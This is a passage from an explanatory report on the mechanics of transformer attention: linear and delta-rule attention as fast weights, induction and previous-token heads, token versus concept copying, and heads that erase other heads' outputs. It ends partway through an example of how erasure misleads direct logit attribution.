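Dong and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that MixiT fails because its attention layers compute only linear functions of their input, and looking something up is not linear. But the whole model is not linear, since it has non-linear MLP layers, and it learns addition modulo 599. A wide enough MLP could in principle do lookups on a fixed mixture of the whole text. The experiments give better evidence than the theoretical argument does that models of this size do not learn to do so.

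The success of Frozen-QK is more surprising, because its W_QK is a random matrix. But a score depends on x_i, W_QK and x_j, and training can still change x_i and x_j. The embeddings, the OV matrices of earlier heads and the MLP layers can learn to write vectors that get a high score from the random matrix. In a two-layer Frozen-QK model trained on retrieval, Dong and colleagues found a first-layer head that attended to the previous token and a second-layer head that attended to the correct answer. These form an induction head, the circuit that standard transformers typically use for such tasks. They also prove that a single layer of attention and MLP with random, frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens, provided the inputs are bounded. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the necessary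 weights.

Learning W_Q and W_K still helps. Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew. Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive in language modelling, which is fair for Fineweb-edu but generous for Wikitext. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, its perplexity was about 12 percent higher than the standard model's on Fineweb-edu and about 34 percent higher on Wikitext. MixiT's perplexity was more than two and a half times the standard model's on both.

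The pattern is different for memorisation. Dong and colleagues trained models to memorise random pairs and measured how many bits they stored per trained parameter. The standard model stored 2.98 bits, though its limit may be higher because it got every pair right. Replacing its learned queries and keys with random ones (Frozen-QK) reduced capacity by about a quarter, to 2.25 bits, and also making attention static (MixiT) barely reduced it further, to 2.18. A fourth variant, with normal attention but random frozen MLP layers, stored only 1.13 bits but scored 100 percent on retrieval. Dynamic attention thus seems to matter much more when the answer is in the text than when it is in the weights.

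### Attention as a matrix built from the text

So far, the dynamic part of attention has been a set of numbers that mix positions. Without softmax, we can rearrange the same computation so that the dynamic part becomes a weight matrix. Write q_i for the query at position i, and k_j and v_j for the key and value at position j. The weighted sum of the values is then

Σ_j v_j (k_jᵀ q_i) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q_i = S_i q_i

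Each term v_j k_jᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of v_j times the b-th entry of k_j. With a head dimension of 64, S_i is a 64 by 64 matrix. The model doesn't need to recompute it at each position, because it can add one outer product per token:

S_i = S_{i−1} + v_i k_iᵀ

S works as a memory. Suppose the model has stored a value v under a unit-length key k, and every other key so far is orthogonal to k. If a later query q equals k, then Sq equals v, because the dot product of k with itself is 1 and with every other key is 0.

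Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that Schmidhuber described networks of this kind in the early 1990s. In those networks, a slow net with trained weights writes the weights of a fast net while it reads the input. In attention without softmax, W_Q, W_K and W_V are the slow weights and S holds the fast ones.

The rearrangement fails with softmax because the exponential of k_jᵀ q_i can't be written as a dot product of two finite-length vectors, one computed from the key and the other from the query. A softmax head therefore has to keep every key and value, and its memory and work per token grow with the length of the text. Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(k_j)ᵀ φ(q_i), where φ is a fixed function applied to keys and queries separately. The rearrangement then works, so the memory stays the same size however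 long the text is.

Capacity is limited because a space of 64 dimensions has room for at most 64 keys at right angles to each other. If a text contains more than 64 associations, some keys must overlap, and a query for one of them also retrieves part of the values stored under others.

### Why adding cannot overwrite

Even a memory with plenty of room has a problem when a value changes. Suppose the model has stored the value 3 under a key k of length one, and the text then gives the new value 5 for the same key. Adding an outer product leaves the old one in place:

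S k = 3 + 5 = 8

The memory now returns a value that never occurred in the text. To get 5 by adding, the model would have to write 2, and computing that 2 requires the value S already held under k.

Schlag and colleagues solved this with a rule that first reads the memory. Their layer retrieves the current value for the key, v̄ = S_{i−1} k_i, and then writes only the difference:

S_i = S_{i−1} + β_i (v_i − v̄) k_iᵀ

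In the example, v̄ is 3, so with β = 1 the layer adds 2 and the memory returns 5. With β = 0.5, it adds 1 and the memory returns 4. The number β, which the layer computes from the current stream vector with a learned matrix and a sigmoid, sets how much of the old value the new one replaces. This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 as a method for training networks. (For simplicity, the formula leaves out φ, which Schlag and colleagues apply to the keys and queries.)

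Writing under k doesn't change the values stored under keys at right angles to k. If another key of length one has a dot product of 0.6 with k, writing the difference of 2 changes what the memory returns for that key by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

A softmax head keeps both pairs instead of adding their values or overwriting the old one. Since the pairs have the same key, any query gives them the same score, and if the head attends only to these two, it returns the average of their values, 4. To return 5, it needs keys that differ in some other way, for instance because they also contain the position. Keeping the old pair is useful if a later question is about the old value.

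Overwriting in S also differs from deletion as this report uses the term. A head deletes by writing the negative of a component into the residual stream, where every later layer can read the result. The delta rule changes the memory inside one layer, and the change affects the rest of the model only when a later query reads from that memory.

Current versions add a way to forget. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) gives the update for Gated DeltaNet, a widely used design from 2025, as

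S_i = α_i S_{i−1} (I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ) + β_i v_i k_iᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket shrinks what S holds under k_i by the factor 1 − β_i and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The factor α_i, which lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the input, then shrinks the whole memory. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, the key in the example still returns 5, while a value of 10 under a key at right angles to it falls to 9.

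One number, β, controls both how much of the old value the layer removes and how much of the new one it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls them separately, so a layer can erase strongly and write weakly, or the reverse. The average score over nine benchmarks rose from 52.07 to 53.11 for purely recurrent models, and from 52.25 to 53.97 for models that also had attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. These modest gains suggest that erasing and writing are worth controlling separately.

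Some very large models already use delta-rule layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, use Kimi Delta Attention, a variant of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over forgetting. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is essentially a scaled-up version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear from 2025. GLM-5.3-Flash uses the same kind of layer. Raschka describes the adoption of these layers mainly as a way to make models cheaper to run, so their spread is not evidence that developers wanted memories they could overwrite.

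None of these models relies on the delta rule alone. The other 24 layers in Kimi K3 attend over the whole text. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 delta-rule layers, but in the other 24 a learned component now selects up to 2,048 positions for each query to attend to.

### Do dynamic weights amount to learning?

A model that computes its own weights while it processes text could be said to learn as it does so. People debated this idea in 2020 in the LessWrong comments on "Can you get AGI from a Transformer?", an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes suggested, with very low confidence, that transformers of any size might be unable to do some things that general intelligence requires. One of his premises was that the matrix multiplications and simple non-linear functions of neural networks can do some kinds of information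 processing only extremely inefficiently.

A commenter replied that attention is not a series of multiplications by fixed matrices. A transformer multiplies the values by a matrix it has just computed from the queries and keys, whereas an ordinary network never computes weights that it then applies to activations. GPT-3 could do tasks it had not seen in training when the prompt described them. The commenter argued that this requires learning the task on the spot, and that the dynamic weights looked like part of the explanation. But the commenter did not know how the mechanism would work, and thought that someone would still have to demonstrate such learning systematically.

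Byrnes objected to the commenter's use of "weights" for the entries of any matrix that multiplies something. The word normally means the numbers that training finds, and changing those numbers is what people call learning. Attention weights are weights only in the commenter's sense, so the fact that they change does not show that the model learns. GPT-3's trained weights stay fixed when it generates text. Byrnes also asked why, if working something out over 96 layers counts as learning, an image classifier with 96 layers would not also be learning.

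He conceded the point about multiplication, though. He had not thought of multiplying one function of the input by another as something that distinguishes transformers, and he agreed that it seemed important for widening the range of possible calculations. (He added that he had never meant "matrix multiplications" to exclude it.)

Byrnes later corrected the essay too, because of a different exchange with the writer gwern about whether neural networks can do tree search. The corrected premise is that any specific architecture can do some kinds of processing only extremely inefficiently. He wrote that he should never have mentioned matrix multiplications and the other items on his list, because the list was too vague. In 2023 he added a warning not to assume he still agreed with the essay.

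Byrnes was right about the word. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) make the confusion easier to avoid by sorting the numbers in such models into three groups: parameters that stay fixed after training, a state that the model carries from one token to the next, and values that it uses for a single step. Attention weights belong to the last group, because the model computes them for one destination and doesn't use them again. The stored keys and values persist, so they are the closest thing in a softmax head to something learned from the text.

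The delta rule supplies some of the argument that Byrnes found missing. S persists from token to token, and each update is a step of gradient descent, the method that trains the whole network. The squared error ½‖S k − v‖² measures how far the memory is from returning v for k. Its gradient with respect to S is (S k − v) kᵀ, and subtracting β times this gradient from S gives the delta rule. A delta-rule layer therefore learns in Byrnes's sense, though the weights it changes are its fast weights.

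However, the layer learns only to return a certain value for a certain key. The slow weights still determine which keys and values it forms and how large β is. GPT-3 has no such layers, so the derivation does not apply to the model the two were arguing about. The presence of dynamic weights does not show whether a model with softmax attention picks up a new task from its context, so one has to test this by experiment.

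## How does a head copy a token from earlier in the text?

A head copies a token by attending to it and then raising its logit. The second step uses only fixed matrices, so researchers can look for copying in the weights without running the model.

### Copying in the weights

In a one-layer model without MLP layers, the full OV circuit is the product of the unembedding, W_OV and the embedding:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

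The entry in row c and column a of M is the amount the head adds to the logit of token c when it attends only to token a. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read.

The diagonal of M contains each token's effect on its own logit, so a copying head should have mostly positive numbers there. To also cover copying among related tokens, Elhage and colleagues chose eigenvalues as their summary. An eigenvector v of M is a mixture of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that mixture.

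Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat" and "cats", and attending to either word adds 2 to its own logit and 1 to the other's. M then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One eigenvector is (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, which means that attending to both words raises both logits. The other is (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, which means that attending more to "cat" than to "cats" raises the logit for "cat" more. The eigenvalues add up to 4, which is also the sum of the diagonal. These sums are equal for every square matrix, so the two measures of copying are related.

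In a real head, M has rank at most 64, so it has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. For any two matrices A and B, the products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so we can compute those of M quickly by reordering its factors to give a matrix that is only 64 by 64.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. In their one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and they reached the same verdict by inspecting the largest entries in the tables. They consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower a token's own logit. Here is such a matrix for two tokens, X and Y:

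| | Attending to X | Attending to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the logit of X | −1 | −2 |
| Added to the logit of Y | 3 | 4 |

M has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but when the head attends to X, it lowers the logit of X by 1 and raises the logit of Y by 3, which is the opposite of copying. This happens because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in almost the same direction. The token X is (1, 0), which equals three times the first eigenvector minus the second. M leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, which gives (3, −3) − (4, −6) = (−1, 3). This could not happen if the eigenvectors were at right angles. M copies only on average, in the sense that its diagonal entries add up to 3.

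One could instead count how many tokens raise their own logit more than any other token's. Elhage and colleagues considered this and similar measures, but thought none fully captured what it means for a matrix to copy. Part of the difficulty is that a head can copy some properties of a token without copying the whole token. In slightly larger models, they often found heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

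### The induction circuit, step by step

A copying head in a one-layer model attends based only on learned statistics. Its QK circuit gives high scores to source tokens that often follow the current token in the training data. If a text introduces an unusual name, "A B", and later repeats "A", these statistics won't direct the head to B unless B was already likely to follow A.

An induction head instead uses the text itself. In "A B … A", it finds what followed A last time. Two heads in different layers do this together:

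1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the position just before and writes A's identity into the stream. The stream at B now holds B and, in a different subspace, a record that the token before it was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer computes a query from A. At B, it computes a key from the record, so the key represents A, not B.
3. The query and the key match, the score is high, and softmax puts most of the attention on B.
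4. The induction head's OV circuit is a copying one, so it raises the logit of B.

This is K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. We can see it in the formula for the score. Leaving out positions and other heads, the stream at source j is W_E t_j + W_OV^prev W_E t_{j−1}, where W_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head. The induction head's score from destination i to source j therefore contains the term

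t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_{j−1}

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before the source. Like M, it has a row and a column for every token. If its diagonal is large and positive, the head matches identical tokens. The source token t_j doesn't appear in this term, but it determines what the head copies.

Every matrix in the circuit is fixed, but the result depends on the text at several points:

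| Step | Fixed after training | Depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head attends from B to A | Preference for the position one back | Ideally nothing |
| Previous-token head writes at B | OV matrix, and so the subspace it writes to | Which token A is |
| Induction head attends from the second A to B | The rule that identical tokens match | The scores, and so the position |
| Induction head raises a logit | OV matrix | Which token B is |

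Suppose a match gets a score of 6 and every other position gets 0. In the text "A B C D A", the induction head puts 0.99 of its attention on position 2 and copies B. In "C A D B A", it puts the same share on position 3 and copies D. The head needs no stored knowledge about which letters go together. According to Elhage and colleagues, the induction head attends to the first token and does nothing if the current token has not occurred before.

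The rule can also make a model's predictions worse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after induction heads formed during training. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

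### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the stream at B contains only B and its position, so a first-layer head cannot use the fact that A came before B to give B a higher score. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information until an earlier layer has moved some between positions. The task in that paper was to give the label that the text had paired with an item, and two layers with one head each and no MLP layers were enough to do it.

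This argument covers only one construction, and one-layer models can do more than it suggests because source positions compete for attention. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) closed most of this gap with a proof. Let h be the number of heads, m the dimension of the vectors and p the number of bits of precision. To solve the task on every text of length n, a one-layer transformer needs h·m·p to grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with fixed h and m, and with p growing only with the logarithm of n, provided the vocabulary has no more than n tokens.

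The proof uses texts of the form

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

Each f is 0 or 1. One of the e's is a question mark and the others are 0, so the correct answer at the end is the f that follows the earlier question mark. In a single layer, each position's score and value depend only on its own token and position. The f's therefore contribute through each head only as a weighted average and a total weight, neither of which depends on where the earlier question mark is. These numbers take up roughly m·p bits per head. Since the question mark could be anywhere, the model must be able to recover any of the k f's from them. The f's are k independent bits, so the numbers from all the heads together must hold at least k bits, regardless of how later processing uses them.

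The theorem does not rule out a large one-layer model handling short texts, but Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in their one-layer models.

What the circuit needs is a key that contains the previous token, and a second layer is only the usual way to get one. Olsson and colleagues built this into the architecture by replacing each key with a learned mixture of itself and the key one position back:

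k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is one trained number per head and σ is the sigmoid. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Ordinary models show this improvement only when they have two or more layers.

Induction can also work in a second way, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2. The earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position vector. The induction head then uses this vector in its query, shifted forward by one position, so it attends to B. This mechanism, called Q-composition, works in GPT-2 because the model adds position vectors to the stream, where heads can copy them.

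### Repeated random tokens

On ordinary text, a head that attends to the right word may be relying on which words usually follow others. Elhage and colleagues ruled this out by using a sequence of tokens sampled at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Nothing in the training data helps to predict such a sequence, but from the second copy onwards a head can predict every token by induction. The heads they had identified as induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the earlier copy.

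Olsson and colleagues, whose larger argument is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, turned this test into a definition. An induction head is one that does two things on repeated random tokens:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The first property belongs to the QK circuit and the second to the OV circuit. This definition has the advantage of working for large models with MLP layers, whose weights are much harder to analyse. In small attention-only models, where both approaches are possible, the behavioural scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measures.

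Many researchers measure only the first property. In a typical test, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026) ran a model on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and averaged each head's attention to the correct earlier token. They counted a head as an induction head if its average was above 0.3. Heads in an untrained model average about 0.006.

However, attention alone can be a poor guide to copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training examples strengthen a given head. It did this less well for induction heads when it scored them only on prefix matching than when it took the whole head into account.

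*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies both tests to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 7 heads score in the top 5 percent on both. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would do so by chance. The count of 7 depends heavily on the cut-off.

The number of induction heads also doesn't show how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying from the context. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary ones even though they had fewer induction heads (4 with scores above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15).

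A stricter test is to replace a head's attention with the attention that the theory predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood's researchers used two-layer attention-only models and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating a head was avoided by replacing its attention instead. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99 percent of the increase. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token avoided about 65 percent. Letting the rule also match on the two preceding tokens added another 10 percent. About a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes in these models is therefore still unexplained.

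### The eigenvalue plot and a correction

Elhage and colleagues also tested the theory on the weights of their two-layer model. If the theory is right, an induction head's OV circuit should have positive eigenvalues so that the head copies tokens, and the matrix in brackets above should have them so that the head matches identical tokens. They plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of each matrix were. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both sets of eigenvalues are positive.

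One could object that this is circular, because they first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition with the previous-token head, which is also what one axis of the plot measures. They replied that strong composition does not imply positive eigenvalues, since a head could just as well combine strongly with the previous-token head to avoid identical tokens.

However, the composition scores they had used came from the code with the bug. To save time, that code reordered the matrices in the product before computing the product's size. Reordering two matrices from AB to BA keeps the non-zero eigenvalues the same but can change the size. For example, if A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then AB contains a 1 and BA is all zeros. The faulty score measured how far an induction head's query draws on the subspace that the previous-token head writes to.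 Induction requires this overlap, so the score picked out induction heads and hid other kinds of composition.

The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The error makes the charge of circularity somewhat more serious, because the faulty score was more specific to induction than Elhage and colleagues knew when they replied to the charge. But their reply is still valid, since the size of a matrix does not determine the sign of its eigenvalues.

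### Inside a previous-token head

A head that attends one position back regardless of the tokens needs queries and keys that don't depend on them. Fittschen and colleagues worked out how this happens in a Llama-architecture model with rotary position encoding. They trained the 127-million-parameter model on 100 million words of English.

The first MLP layer writes nearly the same vector at every position, on top of whatever else it writes. Two previous-token heads, 1.8 and 4.9, build their queries and keys almost entirely from this constant vector. Since both start out the same everywhere, rotary encoding makes the score depend only on the distance Δ between the two positions:

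score(Δ) = Σ_p A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p)

The sum runs over the 32 pairs of dimensions that the encoding rotates. θ_p is the rotation speed of pair p, and the strength A_p and offset φ_p come from the head's weights. If φ_p equals θ_p, the cosine is largest at a distance of 1. Pairs that rotate fast distinguish a distance of 1 from a distance of 2. Without the eight fastest pairs, head 1.8's average attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

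The slowest pairs barely rotate over short distances, so they add nearly the same negative amount to the score of every nearby source. This amount would cancel in the softmax if the constant vector were equally strong at every position, but its strength varies, and its strength at a source multiplies the whole score. Suppose the fast pairs give 20 at distance 1 and 14 at distance 2. If the vector is 1.5 times as strong at the second position, the score there rises to 21 and the head attends to the wrong token. If the slow pairs first subtract 14 from both, the scores are 6 and 0, and the second stays at 0 when multiplied by 1.5. Without the slow pairs, the head's attention to the previous token fell to 0.75.

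Interventions on the first layer confirmed that the previous-token head depends on the constant vector. The table shows their effects on head 1.8's attention to the previous token and on the prefix-matching score of head 5.8, an induction head.

| Change to the model | Previous-token head 1.8 | Induction head 5.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| First MLP layer's output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 |
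| First MLP layer's output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| First attention layer's output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 |

When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads, the induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, which is direct evidence that the induction head depends on them.

They then built the whole circuit by hand in an untrained model. They copied no trained weights but used statistics measured on the trained model, such as which heads took part. Before any training, the four hand-built induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on random tokens. After training on 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for models that started from random weights and 70.9 for models that started from the trained model's weights with new embeddings. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because a mechanism built from a wrong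 theory would probably not have worked. The evidence covers only copying one token after a match on one token, in a single small architecture. The advantage also doesn't last, since other models soon form induction heads.

Some previous-token heads are less purely positional than these two. One is head 4.11 in GPT-2, a standard example of a previous-token head. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits this head's weights into components and finds that its attention from "went" back to "John" depends strongly on components that respond to names. Ablating those components suppresses the attention to the previous token.

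According to *Weights Read and Write Features*, the head in this case mainly writes a signal that the current word follows a name.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Induction heads can do more than copy exact tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends from a word in one language to the matching place in an earlier translation. On random tokens, this head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. The translation head evidently attends to the right place but writes something other than the token there.

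*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have two sets of induction heads. Token induction heads copy the next token exactly. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens. The paper studies Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

They distinguished the two kinds of head by measuring how a head's output affects the prediction of later tokens. For example, one tokeniser splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a prompt containing random tokens, then this word, then the same random tokens again. They recorded each head's output just before the word would recur and inserted it at the same point in a second prompt, whose first half was different so that the model had nothing to copy from. If the inserted output makes "ax" more likely one step later, after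 "w", it probably contained information about more than the next token. The head's concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and phrases. For the token copying score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the increase for the very next token.

Few heads scored highly on both. Single heads had tiny effects on later tokens. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the second token's probability by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the runner-up. In a control test with several random tokens, the largest effect of any head on the second token was at most a third as large as for real words. This suggests that concept heads carry meaningful units, not just lists of tokens.

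Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When "windowpane" is about to recur, token heads attend to the first token of its earlier occurrence, and concept heads attend to the last. Earlier research had found that models collect a word's meaning at its last token. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's copying score and its attention to the expected token was 0.63 for token heads and 0.44 for concept heads.

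Since each head has such a small effect, the ablations are better evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which was a translation, a list of synonyms or antonyms, or an exact copy. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over other text. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
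|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The model can still copy English words when either set of heads is ablated, because the other set can copy them too. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, although ablating concept heads in OLMo also made it worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia, ablating token heads damaged translation too. Feucht and colleagues are not sure why, but they note that Pythia was trained on far fewer tokens (0.3 trillion, against at least 2 trillion for the others), so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

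With its top 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a single line of code that did the same thing. These are individual examples, and the researchers did not measure how often ablated models paraphrase. Ablating too many heads stops the copying altogether. Pythia's versions lost much of the meaning with 32 heads ablated and were more faithful with 16.

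Concept heads seem to carry information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Other heads, which carry information about the task, at least partly determined the output language. Inserting their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. This second intervention did not work between the Spanish–Italian and Japanese–Chinese prompts.

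The two kinds of copying also differ in the fixed weights. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) sums the OV matrices of the top concept heads and applies the result to residual stream vectors, which emphasizes a word's meaning. Doing the same with token heads emphasizes its written form. A head whose OV matrix discards a word's spelling can't copy that spelling, whatever the query, which may be one reason models develop both kinds of head. Some heads do some of both, though. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score in the model, and it also attends to the ends of words.

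## How does a head delete information?

A head deletes a component of the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative.

### Why a model might need to delete

Anything a layer writes stays in the residual stream until another layer subtracts it, and the stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues compare its dimensions to memory or bandwidth. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads can each write to 64 dimensions, for a total of 9,216, but the stream has only 768. MLP layers add to the crowding, since each typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and about as many neurons in later layers have to read from it.

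Components therefore have to share directions, so one that no later layer uses can interfere with those still in use. It can also shift the logits, because the unembedding is applied to the whole final vector. If it is large, layer normalisation also makes the other components smaller.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues conjectured that some components do "memory management", clearing dimensions that other layers have filled. They had seen MLP neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, and attention heads that attend mainly to their own position and whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues. They did not test the conjecture, and they added that such components might delete information only in some cases instead of clearing space routinely.

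### The algebra of deletion

The simplest deleting head has W_OV = −v vᵀ, where v is a direction of length one. Suppose the stream at some position is x = 4v + r, where r is at right angles to v. If the head attends to its own position with weight A, then

W_OV x = −v (vᵀ x) = −4v

x + A W_OV x = (4 − 4A) v + r

If the head attends to its own position with a weight of 1, it removes the entire component along v. A weight of 0.5 reduces that component from 4 to 2. If the head puts nearly all its attention on an attention sink and only 0.05 on its own position, 3.8 remains. The head leaves r unchanged in every case. v is an eigenvector of the head's OV matrix with eigenvalue −1, and all the other eigenvalues are zero.

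The fixed matrix determines which direction the head removes, and the match between query and key determines whether the head removes it and how much. The same head can therefore delete a component at one position and leave it unchanged at the next, which would be the conditional deletion that Elhage and colleagues had in mind.

The result also depends on where the rest of the attention goes. The example with a weight of 0.5 assumes that the other half goes to a token with no component along v. If that token instead has a component of 6, the head subtracts 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, and the stream ends up at −1 along v. Exact deletion therefore requires the head to attend to its own position, unless the component is equally strong at every position. In that case the head can attend anywhere, because its attention weights add up to one.

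W_OV must also have the right scale. With W_OV = −2v vᵀ, an attention weight of 0.5 deletes the whole component along v, and a weight of 1 turns a component of 4 into −4. Layer normalisation changes how much the head deletes, because it divides the stream by its standard deviation before the head reads it. If that halves the vector, the original head reads 2 and removes only 2 of the 4. Training can scale the matrix to suit a typical position, but not every position at once, so deletion in a real model is approximate.

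Several heads can delete the same information together. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can adjust to what the others remove. If six heads each subtracted the full 4, the stream would end up at −20, so the fractions they subtract have to add up to about one.

### Six heads that erase another head's output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. The model has four layers with eight heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. In their paper, erasure means that one component writes to the stream, later components use what it wrote, and then another component reads that output and writes its negative.

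To measure how much of a vector b is present in another vector a, they use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

If a head writes b = (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 5), the ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the head's output is fully present. If a later head writes (−1.8, 1), its ratio is −3.6/4 = −0.9. The stream becomes (0.2, 6), and its ratio falls to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The ratios add because the formula is linear in a, so we can calculate how much each component contributed to a fall in the stream's ratio.

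Janiak and colleagues computed these ratios for every component on 300 random samples of the training data. The clearest case was head 0.2, in the first layer (layers and heads count from zero). After this head writes its output, the stream's ratio stays at about 1 through the end of layer 1, then drops to 0.12 in layer 2's attention. Six of the eight heads there, 2.2 to 2.7, consistently write in the opposite direction to head 0.2's output and together remove a median of 91 percent of it. The middle half of cases runs from 70 to 113 percent, so the heads sometimes write more than is needed to cancel the output.

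The six heads could have negative ratios without responding to head 0.2, for instance if their value biases made them write the same vector whatever head 0.2 did. To test this, Janiak and colleagues blocked V-composition between head 0.2 and the six heads by subtracting head 0.2's output only from the stream these heads use to compute their values. The erasure mostly stopped, whereas it would have continued if the heads were writing a fixed vector. The stream's ratio after the attention layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the six heads' own ratios went to nearly zero. The researchers estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in this layer depends on reading head 0.2's output. With this path blocked, the stream's ratio fell after layer 2, so later components seem to take part in the erasure as well.

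This is good evidence that heads delete information, but weaker evidence that they do so to free memory. The study does not establish what head 0.2 is for, which components use its output before layer 2, or whether anything later uses the cleared directions. It also does not report where the six heads attend, so it doesn't test the 2021 conjecture that erasing heads attend mainly to their own position. Janiak and colleagues stress that the study covers only one head in one small model.

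### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution treats a head's output as if it reached the end of the model unchanged. With erasure, it does not. Suppose the model has to choose between "bottom" and "top":

1. Head 0.2 writes a vector b that favours "bottom" over "top" by 2 logits.
2. In layer 2, the six erasing heads read b and write −0.9b, which favours "top" by 1.8 logits.
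3. The final stream contains 0.1b, which favours "bottom" by 0.2 logits.
4. Direct logit attribution gives head 0.2 a contribution of +2 and the six heads a contribution of −1.8.

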